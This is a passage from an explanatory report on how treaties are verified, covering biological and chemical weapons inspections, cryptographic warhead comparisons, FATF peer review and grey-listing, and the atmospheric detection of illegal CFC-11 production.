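Inspectors looking for biological weapons have a harder task, because a company can use the same tank to grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. In 1991 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether verification was technically possible. *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits* (Pearson, 1997) lists the 21 measures they examined, including satellite surveillance, interviews, sampling and medical examinations. For each measure, the experts asked whether it could distinguish banned work from permitted work, what it would cost and how it would affect commercial secrets. In their 1993 report, they concluded that some combinations of measures could provide useful information. The following year, the convention's members agreed to negotiate a protocol.

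Several governments held trial inspections at working plants. Canada and the Netherlands held one at a large vaccine plant, and Britain held one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant before extending its trials to other industrial and government sites. Britain reported that inspectors could reliably understand a plant's work from its equipment, records and staff while the company protected its trade secrets.

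The trials did more to address the companies' worries than to test the inspectors. There were only a few, the hosts had volunteered, and the main aim was to try out procedures, not to find a hidden weapons programme. A company that volunteers for a trial has no reason to mislead inspectors, unlike the Soviet officials who prepared their institutes to mislead British and American visitors in 1991.

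### The failure of the biological protocol

In *The Strengthened BTWC Protocol*, Dando describes the negotiators' draft as it stood in 1998. Four to six inspectors would visit declared sites chosen at random, normally for no more than 48 hours. They could take samples only if the site's staff offered, and the staff would do the analysis themselves. Dando estimates that governments would declare 1,600 to 3,200 sites worldwide, and that inspectors would make about 80 visits a year to sites other than biological defence facilities. At that rate, each site would be visited on average only once every 20 to 40 years.

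Dando meant these figures to reassure industry, but they also mean that inspectors would rarely visit any particular plant. He defends the visits as a deterrent. He cites Douglas MacEachin, a former senior CIA official, who argued that a government could best hide a weapons programme inside a legitimate one. If the legitimate site were open to visits, the government might move the work to an undeclared site. There it would have to hide all signs of activity, not just the purpose of the work, because another state could request an investigation.

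American drug companies worried about losing their bacteria as well as their documents. In *Biological Weapons Convention*, Woollett, of the industry's trade association, cites a 1999 congressional bill, according to which a single strain could represent much of a company's investment and losing it during an inspection could cost billions of dollars. An inspector could carry bacteria away on a swab, so covering the equipment with a sheet would not be enough. The draft therefore left sampling and analysis to the company. That protected the strain but gave the host control of the laboratory, the weakness that technicians had exploited in FT-34.

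In July 2001 the United States rejected the protocol. The chief US negotiator, Donald Mahley, said it would put national security and confidential business information at risk without improving the ability to verify compliance. An inspection can be both too intrusive and too weak, as it was at the lowest level of access in FT-34. But Mahley's objection about secrecy conflicted with the British trials, in which companies had protected their secrets.

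That December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the talks on the protocol never resumed. In 2004 CSIS asked more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to draw up detailed plans for further trial inspections. Dando and Whitby (2025) still think that an effective convention would probably need declarations, visits and inspections similar to those for chemical weapons.

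### Challenge inspections and managed access

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council can block a member state's request for a challenge inspection if 31 of the council's 41 members vote within 12 hours that the request is abusive. Abstentions therefore make an inspection more likely, the opposite of their effect under the CTBT.

The suspected state receives at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. It must take the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country and let them inside within 108 hours. Inspectors can watch the exits while the two sides negotiate access. Once inside, they normally have up to 84 hours.

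The host can then use managed access, for example by limiting inspectors to a sample of rooms that they choose. Suppose a site has 50 rooms, five of which contain evidence of a violation, and inspectors choose ten at random. They have a 69 per cent chance of entering at least one of the five. If all the evidence is in one room, the chance falls to 20 per cent. The host must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that whatever it has covered or closed off has nothing to do with chemical weapons.

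Britain practised challenge inspections at its own military sites while governments were negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the OPCW has since held mock inspections in countries that volunteered. The procedure is untested on an unwilling host, because no member has ever requested a real challenge inspection. In UNIDIR's *Arms control verification* (2010), the verification specialist Ola Dahlman judged that the political threshold for requesting one was very high. The Acronym Institute credits the OPCW's early inspectors with protecting business and military secrets, but they were visiting declared sites, where nobody had accused the host of a violation.

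### A search in Jordan

In November and December 2014, the CTBTO spent five weeks rehearsing an on-site inspection near the Dead Sea in Jordan. About 40 inspectors searched an area of nearly 1,000 square kilometres with some 150 tonnes of equipment, using 15 of the 17 techniques the treaty allows. In the scenario, an invented country was suspected of carrying out a nuclear test, and role-players acted as its officials.

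The inspectors had to negotiate access as well as search. The treaty lets the host restrict access to areas of up to four square kilometres each. Together these can cover up to 50 square kilometres, a twentieth of the largest permitted search area. An underground test site could fit inside one of them. If inspectors can show that they need to enter, the host must admit some of them for specific tasks.

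The exercise showed that a large team could bring in its equipment and use most of the permitted techniques in the field. But Jordan had invited the inspectors, and the organisers had to simulate the signs of an explosion. A single search also cannot establish how likely inspectors are to find evidence. That would require many searches with the evidence in different places.

### Measuring a warhead behind a barrier

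Inspectors would not need to see secret measurements if they could trust a machine to check them. An information barrier is a device that measures a warhead and shows only whether it passed. It can test for weapons-grade plutonium, for example, because the energies of plutonium's gamma rays reveal the proportions of its isotopes. The two sides agree in advance what proportions count as weapons-grade. A detector in a sealed box measures the gamma rays, a simple computer compares the result with the agreed limits, and the box shows a green or red light and erases the data.

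The host must be sure that the box doesn't store or transmit secrets, and the inspectors that the host hasn't rigged it to show green every time. One solution is to build several identical boxes from simple parts. The inspectors choose at random which box will measure the warhead and which ones they will take apart. They can't take home the box that measured the warhead, but the host doesn't know in advance which one that will be.

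UNIDIR describes British and Norwegian work on verifying the dismantling of a warhead without revealing its design. The two countries built an information barrier and in 2009 rehearsed an inspection in Norway, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed host and Britons the inspectors. They used radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The rehearsal let them practise the procedures but could not show how the equipment would perform on a real warhead or how a hostile government would behave.

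Checking for the right material is also not enough to identify a weapon. All the fakes in FT-34 contained some uranium or plutonium, so a box that checked only for those materials might have accepted them.

### Comparing warheads without revealing their design

A stricter test compares the suspect warhead with one that both sides accept as real. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to do this without recording the secret design. Their method uses an idea from cryptography called a zero-knowledge proof, in which one person proves a statement to another without revealing anything except that it is true.

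The inspectors fire neutrons through the warhead at a set of detectors behind it. Fewer neutrons get through the thick or dense parts, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads each detector with enough counts that a real warhead would bring them all to about the same total. If that total is 1,000, the host preloads 700 counts where 300 neutrons would get through and 400 where 600 would. If the warhead is real, the inspectors see a blank image.

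If a fake lets 500 neutrons through to the first detector instead of 300, the total rises from 1,000 to 1,200. A count of 1,000 typically varies by about 32, its square root, so an excess of 200 is too large to be chance. The preloaded counts also vary randomly, so even the small differences between detectors reveal no information.

The host could try to cheat by preloading the detectors to match a fake. It must therefore prepare two supposedly identical sets, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use on the accepted warhead and which on the suspect one. If the host has altered one set to suit the fake, the inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of using it on the real warhead and seeing a mismatch. Over ten independent rounds, the host's chance of cheating successfully every time is 1 in 1,024.

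Researchers at Princeton tested the method on patterns of steel and aluminium cubes in an experiment published in 2016. Their detectors used droplets that turned into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, which avoided electronics that somebody might tamper with. The equipment could distinguish different arrangements, while matching arrangements produced no picture. In 2018 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated a related method that identified particular isotopes with gamma rays, using depleted uranium and aluminium in place of warhead materials. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists privacy-preserving checks on AI chips among the preparations that an AI treaty would need.

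In these laboratory tests, the researchers knew what the reference object was. Real inspectors would first need a reference warhead they could trust to be real, because if it were a fake, identical fakes would pass every comparison. They could choose one at random from missiles on active duty, since a government is unlikely to arm those with fakes, and then keep it sealed and under constant watch until the test.

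## Peer review with published results: procedure and measured effects

Peer reviewers mostly look at what a government does openly, such as passing laws, supervising banks and prosecuting criminals, and judge whether it does enough. They have no right to search anything, whereas an inspector counting warheads looks for things the host may want to hide. The pressure on a government comes mainly from publication of the review, as with the FATF's reports on money laundering.

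### Belgium's evaluation

FATF assessors compare each country's laws and institutions with 40 recommendations, for example that banks must check who their customers are. They rate the country compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant on each one. They also rate how well the system works as high, substantial, moderate or low on 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities convict money launderers. A country with good laws can therefore still get low ratings for how it applies them.

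The current round of evaluations began in 2024 and should take six years (FATF, 2022). FATF adopted the first two reports, on Belgium and Malaysia, in October 2025 (FATF, 2025).

Under the procedure in FATF (2024), the FATF confirms a team of five or six experts about seven months before the visit. The experts come mainly from member countries and include at least one specialist each in law, finance and law enforcement. The country under review reports how its laws have changed since its last evaluation. The FATF also asks other governments how well the country has cooperated with them, so the assessors have information that the country does not control.

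Four months before the visit, the country sends statistics and case studies on the 11 outcomes. The country must prove that its system works, whereas a nuclear inspector needs evidence of a discrepancy before accusing anyone. If a government cannot say how many money launderers it has convicted, the assessors can lower its rating.

A visit usually takes 13 to 16 working days, including nine or ten days of meetings with officials and businesses. The assessors can ask to meet bankers without a government official present. Before leaving, they give the country a written summary of their main findings. The team assessing Belgium visited in January and February 2025.

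The next stage takes at least 29 weeks. The country comments on two drafts, and three reviewers from outside the team check the second for mistakes and for consistency with other reports. The assessors and the country then meet to resolve what disagreements they can. Every delegation receives the draft six weeks before the plenary, where members make decisions. The plenary spends three or four hours on the most important disputes and can change the text only by consensus, so a country that wants a better rating has to persuade the other delegations.

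After the plenary, governments and partner organisations have two weeks to report serious errors, and the FATF looks into an error only if at least two of them raise it. The FATF normally publishes the report within six weeks of adopting it, though Belgium's took nearly eight. A country that blocks publication enters the review process that can put it on the grey list, the FATF's public list of countries with serious weaknesses.

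FATF's *Belgium's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025) finds that Belgian law largely meets the recommendations after a decade of reforms. ACAMS's *FATF gives Belgium mixed review* (2025), from an association of financial crime specialists, reports that Belgium was compliant or largely compliant with 33 of the 40 recommendations. But Belgium's effectiveness was only moderate on nine of the 11 outcomes and substantial on the other two. Ten years earlier, FATF's *Belgium's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2015) rated its effectiveness as substantial on four. The FATF has changed its method since then, so the lower ratings do not prove that Belgium got worse.

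Moderate ratings on six outcomes are enough to put a country under enhanced follow-up, in which outside experts check its progress. Belgium had moderate ratings on nine outcomes. Malaysia was placed under regular follow-up, which is lighter, according to The Star's *Watchdog upgrades Malaysia’s illicit finance rating* (2025), although assessors found that it struggled to turn money-laundering investigations into convictions. Both countries have three years to complete a list of reforms. Malaysia's list, in FATF's *Malaysia's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing*, includes a sustained increase in prosecutions and convictions.

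The Belgian cabinet agreed in July 2026 on how to coordinate the work, according to news.belgium.be's *Bestuurskader voor de gecoördineerde uitvoering van de FATF-roadmap* (2026). If Belgium does not complete its list, the FATF will send a mission to Belgian ministers. It can then issue a public statement and consider suspending the country's membership.

Belgium came close to being referred for possible grey-listing. The FATF refers a country if nine or more outcomes are rated moderate or low and at least two of them are low. Belgium met the first condition but had no low ratings. It would have been referred if the assessors had rated two of its moderate outcomes one step lower. These ratings are expert judgements, and a government has good reason to argue over every one of them.

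### The grey list and the black list

A country can also qualify for referral if it gets poor ratings on 15 or more of the 40 recommendations, or on three of the six most basic ones. These six cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, sanctions against terrorists, customer checks, record-keeping and reports of suspicious transactions. The thresholds come from the October 2024 rules, which the FATF amended in June 2026.

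Among referred countries, the FATF gives priority to its own members, most high-income countries and countries with more than $10 billion in "broad money" (roughly cash and bank deposits). A country normally has a year to make reforms before it can be listed, or two if it is among the least developed. If it has not done enough by then, it agrees a new action plan and the FATF adds it to the grey list.

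A country that breaks its promises risks a public warning and eventually a call for countermeasures. The black list consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). The FATF asks for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and for tighter checks on business with Myanmar.

Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026) lists 22 places on the FATF's grey list in February 2026. In June the FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina and removed Algeria and Namibia, according to U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). The FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco in October, leaving 18. None of the 18 is an FATF member, though two members, South Africa and Türkiye, have been on the list in recent years.

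allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) follows one country through the process. The FATF listed Côte d'Ivoire in October 2024. The government strengthened bank supervision, made it easier to find out who owns a company, and prosecuted more cases. In June 2026 the FATF judged the plan substantially complete and approved a visit, and in October it took the country off the list. These visits normally last two days, with a team of at least five. That is enough time to confirm that new laws and offices exist, but the team has to rely largely on ministers' assurances that the reforms will last.

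Grey-listing carries no automatic penalty. According to the National Law Review, American banks do not have to apply extra checks to every customer connected with a listed country. Each bank assesses the risk itself, so the economic damage depends on thousands of decisions that the FATF does not control.

### What listing does to laws and capital

The political scientist Julia Morse found in a 2019 article in the journal *International Organization* that listed countries were faster than others to make terrorist financing a crime in the way the FATF required. At the time, the FATF considered a country for listing if it had failed at least ten of the 16 recommendations the FATF thought most important. Morse argues that banks did much of the enforcing, because they learned from the listings where the risks were.

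Her result shows that governments changed the laws the FATF wanted changed, but not that terrorists found it harder to raise money, which would be much more difficult to measure.

In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP, which would be $3.8 billion for a country with a GDP of $50 billion. They used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017.

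This is a very large effect, but it is hard to measure. The FATF lists countries because their institutions are weak, and weak institutions put investors off anyway. Suppose that half of the listed countries also had a banking crisis, which by itself cut inflows by 6 per cent of GDP. A simple comparison with unlisted countries that had no crisis would wrongly attribute an average fall of 3 per cent of GDP to the list.

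Kida and Paetzold tried to separate the effect of listing from other influences on capital flows. They used a machine-learning method to choose, from many economic and political variables, those that best predicted listing or capital flows, then estimated the effect of listing with those variables held constant. The method can adjust only for measured variables. If investors withdrew money because of a corruption scandal that does not appear in the data, the estimated effect of listing could still include that withdrawal.

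Other studies have found smaller effects or none. In a 2016 paper for the Center for Global Development, Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki used records from SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment instructions. They found that listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change. Olga Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro examined international bank flows for 126 countries between 1996 and 2014 and found no effect on average. The studies cover different periods, lists and kinds of money, so they do not directly contradict each other, but it would be unwise to treat 7.6 per cent as the standard effect of a listing.

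A better test would compare countries that just missed the threshold for referral with countries that just reached it, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. But governments contest their ratings up to the plenary, so the countries that narrowly avoid referral may have better diplomats or more allies.

The evidence that listing changes laws is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much money it drives away. Listing can change laws even if it drives away little money, because a finance minister who has read that a listing might cost billions will want to avoid one.

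### Reviews with less publicity or weaker consequences

Other organisations use the same basic method but publish less, or have different means of putting pressure on a country that does badly.

| Review | Who carries it out | What the public can see | What may follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF evaluations | Experts mainly from member countries | Full report and ratings | Public listing, and extra checks by banks |
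| OECD Working Group on Bribery | Two member countries, then the whole group | Full report | Repeated reviews and public criticism |
| UN Convention against Corruption | Two other parties to the convention | A summary; the full report only if the country agrees | Recommendations and offers of help |
| UN aviation safety audits | Auditors from the UN's aviation agency | Scores and unresolved serious safety concerns | Restrictions on airlines by other countries |
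| Nuclear operators' reviews | Staff from other nuclear operators | Almost nothing about individual plants | Pressure from other operators and, in the United States, higher insurance costs |

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, hosts the Working Group on Bribery. The Working Group monitors a 1997 convention under which most rich countries agreed to prosecute companies that bribe foreign officials. The country under review can comment on the report but cannot block it.

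Britain tested this system in December 2006, when its Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by the defence company BAE Systems, citing national security. The Working Group criticised the decision publicly and sent its examiners back to London. In October 2008 it published a report sharply criticising Britain's outdated bribery laws, and warned that other countries' companies and development banks might have to scrutinise British firms more closely. Parliament passed a much stricter law in 2010. The review made delay more embarrassing, though the scandal the case had caused at home also added pressure.

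Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky looked for an effect on bribery itself, using surveys of foreign companies in Vietnam. Few managers will admit to paying a bribe, so the researchers used a method that estimates how many companies have paid one without identifying them. They gave some managers a list of harmless business practices and others the same list with bribery added, and asked only how many of the practices their company had used. If the first group averages 1.5 and the second 1.7, about 20 per cent of companies have paid a bribe.

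In their 2018 article, Jensen and Malesky report that companies from countries in the OECD convention reduced bribery relative to companies from other countries after the Working Group began a tougher phase of reviews in 2010. This evidence is unusually direct because it concerns the conduct the treaty was meant to stop. But it comes from a single country, and American prosecutors were also pursuing foreign bribery more aggressively in those years.

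The review has much less influence over a powerful government that changes its policy. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in enforcing the American law against foreign bribery, which had produced more big cases than any other country's. The Justice Department resumed enforcement that June under narrower guidelines.

The UN Convention against Corruption has far more members than the OECD's, including China and Russia, and its reviews are gentler. Two other countries, chosen by lot, study each member's answers to a questionnaire. They visit only if the government agrees, though most governments do. The reviewers and the government must agree on the final report, and the government decides whether to publish it in full. The reviewers give no ratings, and the members do not debate individual reports. These terms helped bring in almost every country, but they make it hard for a bank,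 journalist or opposition politician to use the results.

### Aviation and nuclear power

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise aviation. Its auditors include experts on loan from governments, so the programme is close to peer review. The auditors check whether a government has suitable laws, enough qualified inspectors and a proper system for licensing airlines and pilots. ICAO at first kept most results confidential, but it now publishes a score for each country and names those with an unresolved "significant safety concern".

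Thailand's case shows how much a published concern can hurt a country's airlines. ICAO auditors found in early 2015 that Thai officials had not properly checked airlines before licensing them. Japan and South Korea soon restricted new flights by Thai carriers. ICAO published a warning about the problem that June, and in December the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which barred its airlines from starting new American routes. Thailand set up a new regulator and re-examined its airlines. ICAO withdrew its public warning in October 2017, but the United States did not restore the rating until 2025.

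Governments used ICAO's findings to decide which foreign airlines to let in, much as banks use the FATF grey list. ICAO itself did not ground any aircraft. Publication works best where outsiders already control something the country wants, such as landing rights or loans.

After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members inspect one another's plants. Experienced staff from other plants spend a few weeks watching how people work and then report to the plant's management. The association does not publish the reports, on the theory that workers speak more openly about mistakes when they don't expect them to be made public.

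A similar American body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, was founded in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident. The sociologist Joseph Rees studied it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the industry's belief that an accident at one plant could close them all, which gives every operator a reason to care about the worst plant. The institute tells utility executives how their plants compare with others, and the industry's insurer considers its ratings when setting premiums.

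These private methods did not always work. The institute criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the government regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute then took its complaints to the company's board, and senior executives left. The company made the biggest changes only after a regulator with legal powers had stepped in.

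Outsiders cannot easily measure how well confidential review works because they never see the reports. This kind of review also depends on the reviewers wanting each other to succeed. Rival military powers have less reason to help each other improve, and each would want proof that the other had corrected a violation.

### What participants think creates pressure

The political scientists Valentina Carraro, Thomas Conzelmann and Hortense Jongen surveyed and interviewed diplomats and officials involved in several international reviews. They distinguished between pressure from other governments and pressure from the public.

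Jongen compared three reviews of anti-corruption policy. Participants considered the OECD group the most authoritative, followed by the Council of Europe's group, GRECO, and they considered the UN review considerably less authoritative than either. Differences in procedure may explain this ranking. The OECD group meets several times a year, and many of the same officials attend, so a delegate whose country has ignored a recommendation has to explain this to people who remember it. In the UN review, only two countries examine each report closely.

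Carraro studied how participants view two kinds of UN human rights review. They thought the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments question each other in public, was good at creating political pressure. They valued the UN's committees of independent experts more for accurate and useful advice. A review might therefore put strong pressure on a government but miss technical problems, or give it excellent advice that it can safely ignore.

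The surveys record what participants believe, which may differ from what changes policy. Officials who have spent years on a review may overrate it, and a diplomat who feels embarrassed in Geneva may not persuade anyone at home to spend money. *Tools for Compliance and Enforcement from Beyond WMD Regimes* (Revill, Katz and colleagues, 2021) similarly finds that domestic politics and rivalry between states weakened reputational pressure in some regimes, though it has largely worked under the Aarhus Convention, an environmental treaty that lets members of the public start a review of a government's compliance.

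### Laws on paper and the burden on poor countries

Critics say the FATF's review process rewards countries for passing laws, whether or not anyone uses them. By the FATF's own count, the share of countries with satisfactory laws and institutions rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. Writing a law is much easier than convicting money launderers, and a government can copy the text from a neighbouring country.

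The political scientist Jason Sharman made this criticism in *The Money Laundry* (2011). He also argued that poor countries adopt costly rules they don't need because they fear being blacklisted. Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, adopted anti-money-laundering rules when it had no financial institutions.

Sharman later tested the rules with Michael Findley and Daniel Nielson. Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails to company-formation firms in over 180 countries, asking for a company whose owner nobody could trace. International standards require these firms to identify their customers. Of the firms that replied, nearly half did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for none. Firms in tax havens, which had been under heavy pressure to reform, followed the rules much more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

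This experiment supports both sides. It suggests that outside pressure can change firms' behavior as well as the law, and that the rich countries that led the campaign had been less strict with themselves.

The FATF responded to the complaint about laws that exist only on paper by adding the 11 effectiveness ratings in its previous round of evaluations, which began in 2014. Belgium's results show the difference these ratings make, because the country would have looked like a success if judged only on its laws.

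But the effectiveness ratings made the second complaint more serious. A poor country can pass a law with few resources, but to show results it needs trained investigators, working courts and reliable statistics. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* reports that 84 per cent of the outcomes assessed in the world's least developed countries were rated low. Such a rating may be accurate but give the government little new information.

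A least developed country can avoid active review by the FATF if members agree that it poses no significant risk, even if it has more than $10 billion in broad money. In October 2026 members also agreed to introduce tailored assessments for countries with little capacity, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). Rich countries still receive some scrutiny, as Belgium did. At the October meeting, members adopted a report on the United States, which is due to be published in December.

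### What reviewers cannot see

Peer reviewers can read a law, count a regulator's staff, examine closed cases and ask bankers whether anyone inspects them. They can also compare what they learn with other governments' experience. This makes peer review a good way to check commitments to build something visible, such as a licensing system or a supervisory agency.

Peer review is poorly suited to finding a particular hidden act. The FATF criticised Denmark's supervision of banks in a 2017 evaluation. Between 2007 and 2015, the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, had handled about €200 billion for foreign customers, much of it suspicious. An employee warned the bank's managers in 2013, but the public learned the full scale only in September 2018, from lawyers the bank had hired to investigate. FATF assessors do not examine customers' accounts, so they could identify the weak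 supervision but were unlikely to measure the laundering it allowed.

The same would be true of a weapons ban. Reviewers reading Soviet laws would not have discovered what Biopreparat was making. Even an honest government may report wrong figures, and reviewers who see only its paperwork can check the method and the arithmetic but not the quantity itself. With greenhouse gases, scientists can also measure what is in the air.

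## Self-reported emissions compared with measurements of the air

The Montreal Protocol relies on governments' own figures and has no inspectors. Each party reports every year how much of each controlled chemical it produced, imported, exported and destroyed. The secretariat compares each country's figures with its limits, and a committee of ten parties reviews late reports and admitted breaches. If a factory makes a banned chemical in secret, its government may report zero in good faith, and the committee would have no reason to question the report.

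One of these chemicals is CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers used in insulating foam and cooling equipment. The parties agreed to end production worldwide by 2010, and from 2006 they reported making almost none. Two independent scientific networks kept measuring the gas at remote sites, as they had since the 1970s.

### An unexpected slowdown

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported that the decline of CFC-11 in the air had slowed. Its concentration fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012. The decline should then have sped up, because old foam and equipment had less and less gas left to leak, but from mid-2015 to mid-2017 the concentration fell by only 1.0 part per trillion a year.

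Scientists convert concentrations into emissions with a simple budget:

emissions = amount destroyed + change in the amount in the air

Sunlight destroys CFC-11 high in the atmosphere, and an average molecule lasts about 57.5 years. Midway through 2002–2012, the air held roughly 6 million tonnes, so about 104,000 tonnes broke down each year. But the total fell by only about 51,000 tonnes a year, so about 53,000 tonnes of new gas must have entered the air annually. Montzka and colleagues used a fuller model, which tracks the flow between three boxes of the atmosphere, and estimated 54,000 tonnes a year. For 2014–2016 they estimated 67,000 tonnes a year, which is 13,000 more, give or take 5,000.

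The 54,000 tonnes broke no rule, since the treaty allows old foam to leak. The rise was harder to explain without a breach. If winds had carried less CFC-11 up to where sunlight destroys it, the gas would have lasted longer and emissions would have seemed to grow. The team tested this with three-dimensional models driven by weather records and found that it might account for up to half of the rise. But a change in winds could not explain why the gap in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had widened by 50 per cent. Most industry is in the north and air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so a wider gap suggests new emissions in the north.

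Old foam was an unlikely source too, because its leakage rate would have had to double in 15 years. If demolished buildings were releasing the gas, emissions should have risen first in the countries that used the most CFC-11 in the 1970s, but emissions from the United States, one of those countries, were falling. The team concluded that somebody was making CFC-11 and not reporting it.

Air samples from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii gave a clue to where the CFC-11 was coming from. After 2012, autumn samples with more CFC-11 also had more of other industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia. Those gases had risen and fallen together for years, but CFC-11 had not risen and fallen with them until then.

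### Tracing the gas to eastern China

The researchers narrowed the search with data from two stations much closer to the source, at Gosan, on a South Korean island, and on the small Japanese island of Hateruma. Instruments there record a spike in pollution when the wind blows from an industrial region. The researchers used weather data to simulate how each plume had travelled, as they explain in Dialogue Earth, and then looked for the map of emissions that best fitted all the spikes.

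*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000 tonnes. The increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and made up at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise in emissions. Nobody could say where the rest came from, because most of the world has no suitable monitoring station nearby.

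The measurements also could not show which industry the emissions came from. According to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, journalists at the New York Times and campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a London-based group, had already reported in 2018 that Chinese foam makers were still using CFC-11.

### The response

China's environment ministry disputed the 2019 findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties, according to *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* in the refrigeration trade publication HVAC&R News. The authorities had begun inspecting factories in late 2018 and closed some illegal plants.

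Emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) puts the drop in that year at 18,000 tonnes, give or take 6,000, which returned global emissions to about their level before the rise. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) puts that region's 2019 emissions at about 5,000 tonnes, also no higher than before the rise. CIRES, a Colorado research institute that took part in the global study, describes the episode as the first known substantive violation of the protocol.

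China's inspectors found far too little illegal production to account for the rise. Without the air measurements, the problem would have seemed minor. Montzka and colleagues think that enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the fall. That is plausible, but the gap between the hemispheres began to shrink around mid-2018, before most of the inspections. Producers may have stopped when the first paper and the press reports appeared, but natural changes in the winds make it hard to tell exactly when emissions began to fall.

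The check worked, but emissions started rising in 2013 and the first paper did not come out until May 2018. Air measurements also capture emissions rather than production, which is what the treaty limits, and the two differ because most of the gas in a sheet of foam stays there for years. Montzka and colleagues cite industry estimates that 4 to 10 per cent of the gas escapes during production and 17 to 50 per cent while the foam is being made, so only about 20 to 55 of every 100 tonnes produced would reach the air early on. Montzka and colleagues estimate that secret production left between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes in foam, which will leak for decades.

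### Reporting under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement also depends on self-reporting, but reviewers examine its reports more closely. Every two years a country must submit its greenhouse gas inventory and describe its progress towards its pledge. Compilers calculate most of the inventory by multiplying the amount of an activity by its average rate of emissions. If a country burns 10 million tonnes of coal and each tonne releases an average of 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, it reports emissions of 24 million tonnes.

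A team of foreign experts then reviews the report, in the country or remotely. In September 2026, six experts from Türkiye, India and Australia spent five days reviewing the Philippines' first report, according to SunStar's *PH, UN experts work together to strengthen climate transparency and action*. Reviewers check whether the report follows the common guidelines and suggest improvements. They can compare the coal figure with fuel statistics, but they do not measure emissions. Afterwards, other governments can question the country online and at a public session. The UN climate secretariat expected 108 parties to still be waiting for this last stage after the November 2026 session, according to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026).

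The first biennial transparency reports were due on 31 December 2024. Green Network Asia's *Countries Submit the First Biennial Transparency Report for Climate Transparency* says that about 90 countries met the deadline. According to WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026), 137 parties had reported by October 2026, and they produce about 85 per cent of global emissions. The least developed countries and small island states may choose when to report. As of July, 14 of the other parties had not submitted everything required.

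The compliance committee writes to governments that are late and offers help. It cannot punish them, and banks and investors do not react to its findings as they do to the FATF's grey list. Its strongest step so far has been to name countries. In October 2026, according to UA.News' *Paris Agreement Committee names three countries without NDCs*, it named the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Senegal and North Korea, which had submitted neither a new pledge nor a report and had not answered any of its messages. It invited all three to a meeting in early 2027.

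The second reports are due on 31 December 2026. In May, the UNFCCC secretariat's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* (2026) listed inventories from 37 countries and the European Union but no complete report. Nearly all of those countries were wealthy or European. The Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026) says Azerbaijan submitted a full report at the UN climate conference in November. If governments behave as they did in the first round, many will miss the deadline.

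### Methane seen from space

Methane inventories are much less reliable than those for burning coal, because some sources leak far more than others. Suppose a country has 10,000 gas wells and assumes that each leaks 5 tonnes a year, for a total of 50,000 tonnes. If 100 faulty wells leak 500 tonnes each and the rest leak 5, the true total is almost twice as high.

Satellites can find such leaks because methane absorbs certain wavelengths of the sunlight reflected from the ground. Some instruments map the whole world in pixels several kilometres wide, and scientists use these maps to estimate national totals, much as they did for CFC-11. Others photograph individual plumes.

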